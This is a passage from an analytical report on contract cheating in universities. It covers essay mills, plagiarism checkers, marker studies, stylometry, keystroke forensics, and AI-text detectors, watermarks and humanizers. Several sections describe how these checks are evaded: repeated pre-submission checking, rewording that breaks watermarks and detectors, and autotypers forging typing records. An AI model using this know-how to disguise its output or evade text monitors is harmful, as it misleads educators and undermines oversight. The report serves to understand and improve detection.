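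A British team bought fewer essays but recorded the purchases in more detail. In *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) posed as a final-year management student called Ryan and contacted five mills about a 2,000-word essay on branding. They paid one mill £250 for an upper-second-class essay and another £170 for a first-class one. The second mill never delivered, so they recovered the money through their credit card company and paid a third mill £370.50.

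Ten academics marked the two essays that arrived. The cheaper one averaged 60.3, and the more expensive one, which only three markers preferred, averaged 59.5. One marker gave the essays 40 and 70, while another gave them 67 and 85. Both would probably pass, but paying an extra £120 for a first does not seem to have led to a better mark. Two essays are too few to draw a general conclusion about price and quality.

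Turnitin gave the cheaper essay a similarity score of 24% and the more expensive one 14%. The largest match with any single source was only 3% for the cheaper essay and 2% for the other, so the matching text must have come from at least eight sources in the first and seven in the second. Many small matches are also common in essays students write themselves, since students cite the same books and use the same stock phrases, so the 24% score is less suspicious than it looks on its own. Medway and colleagues judged that neither score would have raised an immediate concern at their own universities.

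The more expensive essay came with the mill's own similarity report, which showed a score of 6% instead of 14%. The mill may have faked the report, but it may also have used a different checker or excluded the reference list. The earlier tests of Turnitin and PlagScan showed that two checkers can give very different scores for the same text. Whatever the explanation, a customer who relied on the report would have been misled about the score that the university would see.

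### "Plagiarism-free", but for research only

Ryan told the mills that he was worried about Turnitin, which his university used. One mill's representative replied that its writers didn't copy, and another said that the company checked its papers with Copyscape and Plagium, two commercial checkers. When Ryan asked whether he could hand the essay in, both said yes. Representatives of the other three mills told him that passing off the work as his own would be unethical, although one assured him that plagiarism software would never flag it.

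These contradictions are typical of the industry. Draper, Ibezim and Newton (2017), in *Are Essay Mills committing fraud?*, examined 31 essay-mill websites in July 2016. Of these, 26 belonged to companies registered in the UK, and the rest were Australian or American. All 31 guaranteed plagiarism-free work and stated that customers should use it only for research.

It is hard to see why an essay sold only for research would need a guarantee of originality. A student who only wanted to read it for ideas would care whether it was accurate, but would have little reason to care whether Turnitin could match it. Draper and colleagues could see almost no use for the guarantee unless the customer meant to submit the essay. They considered whether mills might be worried about copyright, but a company would deal with that internally and wouldn't need to advertise it. The research-only condition mainly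 protects the mill, which can point to its terms if accused of helping students to cheat.

Draper and Reid-Hutchings, in *Are essay mills committing fraud?*, repeated the survey in July 2019. Six of the sites had closed or become inaccessible.

| | July 2016 (31 sites) | July 2019 (25 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of plagiarism-free work | 31 | 21 |
| Work is for research only | 31 | 24 |
| Customer can specify the grade | 20 | 13 |
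| Potentially misleading advertising | 8 | 17 |

The last row covers sites whose advertising could suggest that students may submit the work as their own. Some of the increase may reflect a stricter standard, because the researchers took account of recent rulings by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority. One ruling, from November 2018, concerned a mill whose website promised "plagiarism free" work and a guaranteed grade. The authority decided that customers would expect to be able to submit the essay without risk.

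The mills' guarantee against plagiarism is often true in the narrow sense that the ghostwriter didn't copy. Universities had spent years telling students that a similarity checker would examine their work for plagiarism, and mills could truthfully promise that their essays would pass.

### When students can see the verdict

An essay mill can promise a low similarity score more confidently if it can check the essay first. A pre-submission check, which means running a text through a monitor or a copy of that monitor before handing the text in, helps cheats in two ways.

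Students who have reworded an existing text can use a plagiarism checker to find out whether they have changed enough. Suppose that the checker flags 80% of reworded essays, and that each new version has the same chance of being flagged. A student who sees no results has a 20% chance of getting through. A student who can check three versions and submit the first that passes will fail only if the checker flags all three, which has a 51% chance of happening (0.8³). With ten checks, the figure falls to 11%. The checker's sensitivity in practice has dropped from 80% to 51% or 11%, although the software hasn't changed, because students submit only what they know will pass. These figures are too low in that successive versions of one essay aren't really independent. But they also leave out the help students get from a similarity report, which highlights the matching passages so that they don't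 have to guess what to change.

A custom-written essay should pass a plagiarism check, but the buyer can't tell whether the ghostwriter copied, as happened in three of Lines's purchases. The buyer also can't easily complain to anyone, and Medway and colleagues found that some mills take the money and deliver nothing. A similarity report from the software the university uses is one of the few assurances a buyer has reason to trust. A mill that sees the report first can also use the university's monitor for quality control, by returning a copied essay to the writer before the customer receives it.

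For several years, Turnitin sold such reports to individuals through a service called WriteCheck. *Turnt in For What?* (2018), by the University of Melbourne's student union, reported that WriteCheck used the same technology as the version for universities and compared essays with more than 600 million student papers. Students could pay to have up to five essays checked at a time. In 2019, Research Professional News asked a UK mill for the price of a master's-level essay on Chinese politics. The mill quoted £117.92 and offered to include a plagiarism report from "Turnitin/WriteCheck". The reporters did not buy the essay, so they couldn't confirm that the report was real.

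Turnitin stopped selling WriteCheck credits on 20 November 2019. In *Supporting Originality From the Start*, Schreiner (2019), the company's chief product officer, said that WriteCheck had become redundant because students could now view their full similarity reports several times in their university's own system before final submission. She did not mention essay mills. The service closed completely the following summer, according to Turnitin's *WriteCheck officially closed on June 30, 2020*, which directs students to their institutions instead.

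The closure didn't stop mills from advertising Turnitin reports. Times Higher Education's *We'll write for you, plagiarism-free* (2021) describes a website that promised a free Turnitin report and claimed to check every assignment for plagiarism twice. Turnitin replied that its products weren't involved and that people often use its name for any similarity checker. Turnitin may well be right, but a report that isn't genuine can still reassure a customer who can't tell the difference.

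Students still have several ways to get a genuine similarity report. Chapman University (2025) announced in December that its staff and students could use Turnitin Draft Coach, an add-on for Microsoft Word and Google Docs that allows up to three similarity checks per document. Individuals could also pay for a check themselves. Plagiarism Today's *PlagScan Ending Private Plans* (2024) lists alternatives for people who had lost access to PlagScan, including Scribbr, a Turnitin partner that charged $20 for a single check of up to 7,499 words. Turnitin has stopped selling reports to individuals under its own WriteCheck brand, but students can still get one without their university's permission.

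Letting students see their reports helps honest students find a quotation that lacks quotation marks, or a source they forgot to cite, before it leads to an accusation. Early checks therefore prevent some false flags as well as some true ones. But the software can't distinguish a student who learns to paraphrase properly from one who learns how much rewording avoids a flag, since both end up with a lower score.

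Turnitin limits what students can learn in two ways. A cap of three checks makes repeated testing harder, although even three checks made a large difference in the example above. Draft Coach uses Turnitin's usual similarity matching but doesn't show whether a text looks AI-written, according to the University of Missouri System's *Draft Coach available January 6, 2025!*. Students therefore can't use it to practise against the AI detector.

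A pre-submission check also requires the student to trust whoever runs it. Viper, a checker founded in 2007, belongs to All Answers Limited. Anyone who scanned a document under its 2016 terms, which Foltýnek and colleagues quote, agreed that after nine months the company would add it to a database of student essays and publish it on one of its websites for other students to use. The company later shortened the period to three months and then removed the clause. Viper told the researchers that it doesn't use essays without the author's explicit consent, and Viper now guarantees not to publish paid scans.

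Draper and Reid-Hutchings report that All Answers also trades as UK Essays, an essay-writing company. Years earlier, testers at HTW Berlin, a German university, had noticed that Viper and an essay-writing service had the same street address and phone numbers that differed only in the last digit. They concluded that some supposed plagiarism checkers were just collecting material for paper mills. An honest student who used Viper to avoid an accusation of plagiarism could therefore supply an essay for others to copy.

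### Did similarity checkers create the market?

Medway and colleagues cite earlier research in which students plagiarised less when they knew that Turnitin would check their work, which suggests that checkers discourage copying. There is much less evidence that students who would have copied buy bespoke essays instead, so it is not clear that universities drove students to essay mills by making copying too risky.

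Custom-written essays were sold before plagiarism checkers existed. By the 1970s, term-paper mills sold both custom-written and prewritten papers on university campuses, according to Draper and Newton (2017). Checkers could still have made the trade grow, but so could many other changes that happened at about the same time.

*How internet essay mills portray the student experience of higher education*, a study of 95 essay-mill websites, argues that the trade benefited from two changes. The first was universities' move from exams to coursework, since students can't submit a bought essay in an exam they sit in person. The second was the internet, which made it easier to advertise, take payment, customise an order and deliver it discreetly. Ready-made websites let people open a mill without technical skills, and services such as PayPal handled payments in foreign currencies. Lancaster's prices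 suggest that customers could also hire writers in countries with lower wages. These changes would have made bespoke essays cheaper or easier to buy even if universities had never used plagiarism checkers.

Lines argues that ghostwriting and plagiarism software spread for the same reasons, including the internet, record enrolments and a more commercial view of education. If she is right, both would have grown even if neither had affected the other. A graph showing that essay mills multiplied after Turnitin arrived would therefore be weak evidence that Turnitin caused their growth.

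The guarantees on mills' websites are better but limited evidence of influence. They show that sellers expect customers to worry about checkers and have adapted their advertising, and perhaps their products, accordingly. They don't show how many customers would have copied an essay, written their own or still bought one if there had been no checkers. Students also still submit texts that a checker might recognise. Curtis and colleagues estimated that submitting prewritten work from file-sharing sites was more common in Australia than buying assignments.

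Plagiarism checkers probably changed what essay mills sold more than how many students wanted to cheat. Sellers whose customers faced Turnitin had good reason to offer new work instead of old papers, and cheap labour and online payment let them do so at a price students could afford. None of these studies measured the effect, so this is a judgement about which explanation fits best.

Measuring it would be difficult even with better access to the mills. Their public feeds show students' orders but not their universities, so researchers can't use them to compare universities with and without checkers. The feeds may also leave out orders that favoured writers claimed early, and repeat orders posted on several sites. Surveys do record where students study, but they rely on students to admit what they did. It is probably too late for a clean comparison, since checkers are now widespread and AI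 models have given students a cheaper source of new text.

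## Detecting who wrote an essay

When a similarity checker finds copied text, the university can show the student the source. Goldbach (2026), who built such software for a decade, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that nobody could argue with a matching sentence and a publication date. An essay written to order has no source, so the university has to ask whether this student wrote it. The available evidence is the marker's judgement, a comparison with the student's earlier writing, and records of the writing process. This evidence can raise or lower the estimated probability that the student wrote the essay, but it rarely identifies another author.

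### What markers notice

The most careful tests of markers took place at Deakin University in Australia. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating*, describe a pilot study and a larger follow-up. In the pilot, seven markers each read the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, 14 written by students and six that the researchers had bought from contract cheating websites. The markers, who had been asked to look for bought work, detected 62% of it and correctly cleared 96% of the students' own work. They made only 42 judgements of bought essays, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

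The larger study involved 15 experienced markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. The researchers bought 48 assignments from 13 websites, and students volunteered their own work for comparison. Each marker judged 20 assignments, six of them bought, then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 new ones, again including six bought ones. This gave 600 judgements.

For the workshop, the researchers chose the assignments that had caused the most mistakes. Markers from the same course debated whether each one had been bought, learned the answer, and wrote down what they would look for next time.

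| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58% | 82% |
| Specificity | 83% | 87% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 59% | 73% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the rise in specificity was not. The workshop may not explain all of the improvement, because no group of markers judged the second batch without attending it. The markers could have improved through practice alone, or the second batch could have been easier. Results also varied a lot between subjects. The two marketing markers found a third of the bought assignments before the workshop and all of them afterwards, but each figure is based on only twelve judgements.

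Dawson and Sutherland-Smith decided not to publish their views on which features reveal that an essay was bought. They thought the evidence was too weak and expected essay mills to use any published list to improve their products.

Markers do much worse when nobody has told them to look for contract cheating. The academics who marked the essays bought by Lines and by Medway and colleagues did not suspect it, even though some of Lines's essays still had unfilled prompts on the title page. The comparison with Deakin is loose because different markers read different essays. But the gap between 0% in the earlier studies and 58% at Deakin is large, and suggests that markers' success depends heavily on whether they are considering the possibility of cheating. Ordinary marking is probably closer to the earlier studies than to Deakin's, which would help to explain why universities catch so few cheats.

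### How many flags would be right

In the larger Deakin study, 30% of the assignments were bought, because the researchers needed enough of them to measure how often markers caught them. Even with that many, about two in five of the untrained markers' flags were wrong. Bought work would be a much smaller share of assignments at a real university, so a larger share of flags would be wrong.

Suppose again that 350 of 10,000 essays are bought. The table applies the markers' sensitivity and specificity to those essays.

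| | Bought essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained markers | 203 | about 1,640 | 11% |
| Trained markers | 287 | about 1,250 | 19% |
| Markers in the pilot | 217 | about 390 | 36% |

The trained markers would find the most bought essays, but a flag from a marker in the pilot would be almost twice as likely to be right, because the pilot's markers wrongly flagged only 4% of honest essays, compared with 13% for the trained markers. When honest essays outnumber bought ones by almost 28 to one, slightly reducing the share of honest essays wrongly flagged improves the reliability of a flag more than greatly increasing the share of bought essays caught.

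The 3.5% base rate is an assumption, and the true share of bought essays is probably smaller. If only one in 200 essays is bought, fewer than 2% of the untrained markers' flags would be correct.

The markers' error rates might also be different in real marking. Markers asked to find the bought essays in a pile will probably flag more readily than markers whose flag could start a misconduct case against a student. If so, specificity in real marking is higher than 83% and sensitivity is lower than 58%. The 11% therefore isn't a forecast for any particular university.

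### Comparing an essay with earlier work

A marker who knows a student may notice that an essay doesn't sound like them. Software can make the same comparison by counting features of the writing. Burrows's Delta, a well-known method, compares how often texts use very common words. These words are useful because writers need them whatever the topic and choose them without much thought.

The program first works out how often each word appears in essays by many students, and how much this varies between essays. For both the new essay and the student's earlier work, it then expresses each word's frequency as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that rare and common words count equally. The distance between the two texts is the average size of the gap between these numbers across all the words. Here is an invented example with three words.

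| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Earlier essays | New essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 3.0% (0.5) | 3.5%, or +1 | 2.5%, or −1 | 2 |
| but | 0.5% (0.1) | 0.6%, or +1 | 0.6%, or +1 | 0 |
| which | 0.4% (0.1) | 0.3%, or −1 | 0.4%, or 0 | 1 |

The distance is (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1. The program flags the essay if this distance is above a chosen threshold.

Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools*, tested this idea on 131,095 essays by 10,095 Danish students. They compared a version of Burrows's Delta that used 150 words with a neural network that learned its own features from short sequences of characters. The network scored each pair of texts for similarity from 0 to 1. To judge a new essay, the program combined the essay's similarity scores with all the student's earlier essays, giving a recent essay about 3.3 times the weight of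 one written a year before.

The researchers had no confirmed ghostwritten essays, so for each of 3,688 students they used a random essay by someone else as the ghostwritten case and the student's own latest essay as the honest one. The neural network caught 89.6% of the substituted essays, but 14.1% of the essays it flagged were the student's own work. Burrows's Delta caught 80.6%, and 35.7% of the essays it flagged were the student's own.

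The share of wrong flags, 14.1%, is low partly because half of the test essays were substitutes. It implies the network wrongly flagged nearly 15% of honest essays. With 350 bought essays among 10,000, it would correctly flag about 314 and wrongly flag about 1,420, so only 18% of its flags would be right, almost the same as for Deakin's trained markers. Stavngaard and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, which would raise that 18% to about 23% but catch fewer ghostwriters. They recommend using the system only to alert a teacher, who should make the final decision.

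Turnitin has built a commercial tool to help detect who wrote an essay, called Authorship Investigate. *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019) tested an early version with 24 experienced markers from five courses. Each marker judged 20 assignments, six of them bought, then read the software's report on each and could change their judgment. The share of bought assignments they detected rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false positives.

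The markers judged the same assignments twice, so an easier second batch can't explain the improvement. But a second look might have helped even without a report, and the study had no group that looked again without one. With the software's help, these markers did about as well as the untrained markers in the previous study did without it, so differences between groups of markers may matter as much as the software does.

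Style comparison needs earlier work that the student definitely wrote. A new student has none, and Stavngaard and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than five texts. The earlier work also needs to be similar in kind, since a lab report may be a poor guide to how a student writes a history essay.

Students' writing also changes for honest reasons, and education is supposed to change it. Lorenzen, Hjuler and Alstrup (2019), in *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School*, used the same collection of Danish essays to compare students' later work with their first essays. On average, the similarity fell over three years of high school. The researchers note that a sudden change could indicate cheating. It could also follow a good course on academic writing, or a student's decision to take an assignment more seriously.

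If a student uses the same ghostwriter throughout a degree, the university's samples of the student's writing will be the ghostwriter's work, and each new bought essay will match them. If the student eventually writes something without help, the software may flag that instead. This kind of cheating is easier with a freelancer hired directly than with an essay mill, where each order goes to whichever writer claims it. Stavngaard and colleagues acknowledge that their data must contain some ghostwritten essays under students' names.

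AI has made it easier to get an essay that matches a student's own style. A teacher quoted in Education Week's *AI Can Mimic Students' Writing Styles* (2023) raised the possibility that a student could train a model on their own writing. Style comparison works best when the essay's supplier has never seen the student's work, which teachers can no longer safely assume.

### Records of the writing process

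A university can look at how the document was produced instead of studying the finished text. TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide for investigators, covers document metadata, revision save identifiers, and login records and internet addresses from the university's learning system.

Metadata is information a file carries about itself, such as the author's name, the creation date and the total editing time. Some of the essays Lines bought still named someone else as the author. Revision save identifiers are numbers that Microsoft Word attaches to text to show which editing session it came from. An essay written over two weeks will normally contain many of them, while one pasted in at a single sitting may contain very few. If two students' files share identifiers, one may have started as a copy of the other.

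All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A student may write in Google Docs and paste the result into Word, borrow a parent's laptop, or start from a template that the whole class uses. Metadata is also easy to lose or change, so an investigator can infer little from its absence.

A document's version history shows how the text grew. If 1,000 words appear all at once, the student may have pasted them from somewhere. A student can avoid this sign by typing out the bought or AI-written text, so researchers have turned to a more detailed record, the timing of each key press.

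Keystroke timing can help identify who typed an essay. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes a program that used keystroke records to judge whether the same person had typed two essays. When tested on people who had taken a writing test more than once, the program had an equal error rate of 4.7%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly separated 4.7% of the pairs by one person and wrongly matched 4.7% of the pairs by different people. Such a program could expose an impostor who sits an online test, but not a student who types out a bought essay, because the student is the typist.

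To catch that student, a program has to distinguish composing from copying. People tend to pause before difficult phrases when composing, because they are still working out what to write, and type more steadily when copying. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) measures this as the correlation between pause length and the complexity of the text that follows. The correlation is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

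Condrey, who works for a company in the field, then built a classifier from seven features of typing and tested it on records from 4,971 writers. Given one genuine session and one copied or forged session, it would pick the genuine one 83% of the time. That is well above chance but a weak basis for an accusation. The method also works less well for some writers. People who dictate leave no keystrokes for their first draft, and a screen reader can change the timing of a blind student's typing. Slow typists and people writing in a second language may pause so often that even their copying looks like composing.

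In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on real AI-assisted answers. Participants first answered questions unaided. In a second session, some typed out ChatGPT's answers and others paraphrased them. The researchers scored each detector out of 100, combining how much of the cheating it found with how many of its flags were right.

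| | Copied from ChatGPT | Paraphrased from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors using average timings and text features | 90–91 | 76 |
| Neural network using the sequence of key presses | 82 | 87 |

The first two detectors were much worse at catching cheaters who paraphrased, presumably because someone rewording a text has to stop and think. The neural network did better on paraphrased text but worse in many other tests. When the researchers trained detectors on one collection of typing and tested them on another, some scores fell to about 65 or lower. A detector that flagged everybody would score 67 on an evenly split test.

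The setting also favoured the detectors. The system blocked pasting, and participants always did the honest session first, so they may have typed differently in the second session partly because the task was familiar. Universities have much less control over how students write take-home essays. Rajesh Kumar, one of the researchers, says in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty* (Ferlazzo, 2026) that the ideas still need testing outside the laboratory. He also cautions that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself.

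### Programs that imitate typing

Students have already found a way to fake version histories. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes "autotypers", programs that type a finished text into a document at a human pace and add false typos, deletions and revisions. Sellers advertise them to students on TikTok and YouTube. Constantin's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (2026) points out that some companies profit from both teachers and students. Grammarly, for example, offers teachers a tool that checks a document's history and students one that rewrites AI text.

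The advertisements are good evidence that sellers expect teachers to check version histories, but they don't show how often autotypers succeed. A version history is probably fairly easy to fake, since it mainly records what changed and when. Keystroke records contain much more detail that a forger has to get right.

Even so, Mehta and colleagues found that forged keystrokes could fool some detectors. Their program gave a new text the timing patterns of genuine typing. Its forgeries passed more than 93% of the time against the two detectors that used average timings, but the neural network caught every one. After the researchers retrained the detectors on examples of the forgeries, none got through.

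This result offers limited reassurance because the researchers had the forging program and could produce as many examples as they liked. They warn that the retrained detectors might fail against a different program. A university would need examples of each new autotyper before it could train a detector to catch it, and forgeries might pass in the meantime.

Condrey argues that the link between pauses and meaning will be harder to forge than typing rhythm. To imitate it, a program would need to pause in places that suit the text, make plausible revisions, and keep the small variations within words consistent with both. This argument is reasonable for today's autotypers, but language models are good at estimating which parts of a text are hard to predict, so it seems unwise to assume the link will stay hard to forge.

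Process records can also count against honest students. *Detecting Plagiarism based on the Creation Process*, a 2016 proposal for checking logs of students' work, warned that a student who needs little rework risks looking like a cheat. Some people plan an essay in their heads or on paper and then type it almost straight through. A university that treats frequent revision as the sign of honest work will tend to suspect these students, while those who cheat can use an autotyper to fake as many revisions as they want.

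### Why suspicion is easier than proof

Many academics suspect contract cheating but do nothing formal about it. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith cite a survey in which two-thirds of 916 Australian academics had suspected it at least once, and nearly 40% at least five times. According to Times Higher Education's *Contract cheating ‘ripe to explode’*, almost half of staff with suspicions had either taken no action or dealt with the matter themselves. Most of those who didn't refer their suspicions thought the cheating would be impossible to prove.

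One lecturer quoted in *Impossible to prove*, a guide for educators, said that bought essays are original, so "even if you have a suspicion.... you have no proof". But the university upheld more of the cases staff referred than it rejected. Staff may be too pessimistic about proving cases, although they probably referred their strongest ones, and the university might have rejected weaker ones.

TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2022) advises universities to use the civil standard of proof, the balance of probability, rather than proof beyond reasonable doubt. This means that cheating must be more likely than not. It also advises that one or two signals justify further investigation but are not enough to substantiate a case.

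The earlier figures show why. With 350 bought essays among 10,000, a trained marker's flag is right 19% of the time, far short of the standard. If the university then ran the flagged essays through software as accurate as the Danish neural network, about 257 bought essays and 184 honest ones would fail both checks. A student flagged twice would have a 58% chance of having cheated, and accusing everyone flagged twice would mean accusing 184 innocent students.

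Even the 58% figure assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. They probably don't, because a sudden improvement in a student's writing, for example, may both cause the software to flag an essay and make a marker suspicious. The second flag then adds little evidence. An unfamiliar author's name in the file or a login from an unexpected place adds more to a case, because neither depends on the essay's style.

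A plagiarism panel can check a matched source for itself, but it has to take much of the evidence about authorship on trust. It can't tell from a similarity of 0.4 or a typing correlation of 0.1 that the student cheated. Only the student and the supplier know for certain, and essay mills promise their customers confidentiality. A marker who is rightly sure that a student cheated may therefore have no evidence that would persuade someone else.

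Investigators can also interview the student, for example by asking how they found a source or why the argument changed between drafts. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith suggest such interviews, but worry that students who speak English as an additional language could perform badly even when the work is their own. Gortmaker (2026), in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, sees a record of the writing process as a starting point for conversations about writing and AI. An honest student can use the record to explain how the essay developed. A student who bought the essay may also have a convincing record, but will find it harder to explain decisions that someone else made.

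## AI-written essays, AI detectors and humanizers

Before ChatGPT, the essays students bought were often written in Kenya, where Lancaster found most of the freelancers selling essays on Fiverr. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that at least 40,000 people in Nairobi wrote essays for pay at the trade's peak, and that the work then shrank to almost nothing. Competition from ChatGPT, which was free, is enough to explain the decline, whether or not universities were catching anyone.

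According to the same report, the remaining jobs are mainly humanizing AI drafts. A humanizer is a person or program that edits AI text so that it passes as human writing. These jobs are better evidence than bespoke essays that a monitor can change what sellers offer. Ghostwriters sold original essays long before anyone could check for copying, but customers would have little reason to pay for human-looking text if nobody were checking for AI. Some customers may want to fool a suspicious marker, so AI detectors probably aren't the whole explanation.

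### ChatGPT and the similarity checkers

An essay from ChatGPT, like a bespoke essay, is newly written, so a similarity checker finds little to match. Khalil and Er (2023), in *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, asked ChatGPT for 50 essays of 500 words on topics such as robots, global warming and spam emails. They checked 25 with Turnitin and 25 with iThenticate, which is made by the same company. The average similarity score was 13.7% on Turnitin and 8.8% on iThenticate, and 40 of the 50 essays scored below 20%. The highest score, 64%, went to an essay on the laws of physics, probably because Newton's laws can be stated in only a limited number of ways.

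Khalil and Er then asked ChatGPT whether a chatbot had written each essay. It answered yes for 46 of the 50, and they concluded that it was better at this than the similarity checkers. But they gave it no essays by people, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The test measured ChatGPT's sensitivity (92%) but not its specificity.

### How AI detectors work

AI detectors have no source to find, so they look for traces a model leaves in its word choice. The simplest ones measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually picks one of the likelier ones. A detector can run a similar model over a finished text and record how probable each word was. Detectors usually summarize these probabilities as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each point.

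Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. For three less expected words, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/10 and 1/25, the perplexity is 10. The commercial detector GPTZero also uses burstiness, meaning how much the predictability varies across the text, according to the research group Epoch AI. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes many small changes to a text and checks whether they lower its probability. AI text tends to be near a probability peak, so almost any change makes it less probable.

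These measures need only a language model whose probabilities resemble those of the model that wrote the text. They can misclassify text when a person writes predictably or an AI model writes unpredictably. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC (the area under a curve of sensitivity against false positives), which is the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues found in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that rewording cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) found that two perplexity-based detectors did worse than guessing on AI-styled rewrites by 2026 models, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39.

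Other detectors are classifiers, which learn to tell human text from AI text by training on large collections of both. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier and doesn't use perplexity. Its developers repeatedly look for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on them. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it needs current examples. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested an old open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At a standard threshold, it wrongly flagged 95% of the human-written passages. The University of Kentucky warns its staff that detectors' effectiveness changes as companies release and update their AI models, often within a semester.

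A model's provider can make its text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In a well-known scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues tested, a secret rule uses each word to sort the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green ones. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, give or take 7. Fewer than one in ten million human passages would have 140 or more. But if rewording brought a watermarked passage down to 110, it would not stand out, because about 9% of human passages would have at least that many.

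Sadasivan and colleagues tested how well a detector could identify watermarked passages after rewording. The passages were about 300 words or word fragments long, and the detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of human text. Detection fell from 99.8% to 81% after one rewording program and to 55% after another. After five rounds of rewording, it fell below 20%. Someone who collects enough watermarked text can also work out part of the watermarking rule and write passages that the detector mistakes for watermarked text.

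Watermarks also depend on the cooperation of every provider a student might use. A university can't detect a watermark without the provider's rule or a tool that applies it, and a student can switch to a model that doesn't add one. Open-weight models make this hard to prevent, because anyone can download one, run it without the developer watching, and leave the watermark out.

A provider could instead store everything its model writes and let universities search it, much as Turnitin keeps student essays. One such system still recognised almost all AI text after one rewording, but only about 60% after five. This approach would require providers to keep users' conversations, and it could also incriminate honest students. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a teacher could ask the model to reword a student's own essay. The store would then contain a close match, so the student's original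 would look like AI text.

### The theoretical limit and a reply

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector and depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and the model write identically, and 1 if no text could come from both.

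The texts that a detector flags form such a set. The share of AI texts it flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2 the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A university could catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging just 1% of human ones only if the TV were at least 0.89.

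Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found this in a simplified artificial language and in estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size, but they acknowledge that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult. The formula can also be used in reverse to make a rough estimate of TV from a detector's AUROC. Pangram's lowest AUROC on any combination of genre and model in Jabarian and Imas's test was 0.9979, which is possible only if TV was at least about 0.93. This suggests that the theoretical limit was not yet much of an obstacle to detecting ordinary output from the leading models of 2025. Humanizing is an attempt to reduce TV deliberately.

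Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can work even if the distance between AI and human text is small, as long as it has enough text. Suppose that 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human sentences have some feature, and that sentences are independent. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is then 0.2. Checking one sentence for the feature gives an AUROC of 0.60, counting it across 25 sentences gives about 0.93, and counting it across 100 gives 0.998. In general, the amount of text needed grows with 1/TV², so a detector needs about four times as much text if the distance is halved.

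The two results are compatible, because the limit applies to whatever text the detector judges at once, and TV is larger for ten essays than for one sentence. Detection therefore depends partly on how much text from a single source a university can get. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases such as a Twitter account, where an investigator can collect hundreds of posts and one program may have written them all. A university can't get more text from an essay of fixed length. It could pool a student's essays from a year, but the student may have written some of them and used AI for others. Sentences in one essay also aren't independent, so 100 real sentences would help less than the example suggests.

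### Error rates before and after humanizing

University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas ran one of the most careful independent tests of AI detectors. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four leading models write matching passages. They then ran the AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. The table shows the range of results across genres and, for AI text, across models.

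| | Human text flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |

The first two columns use thresholds that suited this collection, so they probably overstate the detectors' accuracy a little. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by one model. Jabarian and Imas also considered an institution that accepts at most 0.5% false positives. Pangram would still miss less than 1% of unhumanized AI text, and Originality.ai would miss between 1% and 23%, depending on which model wrote it. GPTZero would miss all of it, because about 0.7% of the human passages scored so high that no usable threshold would classify them as human.

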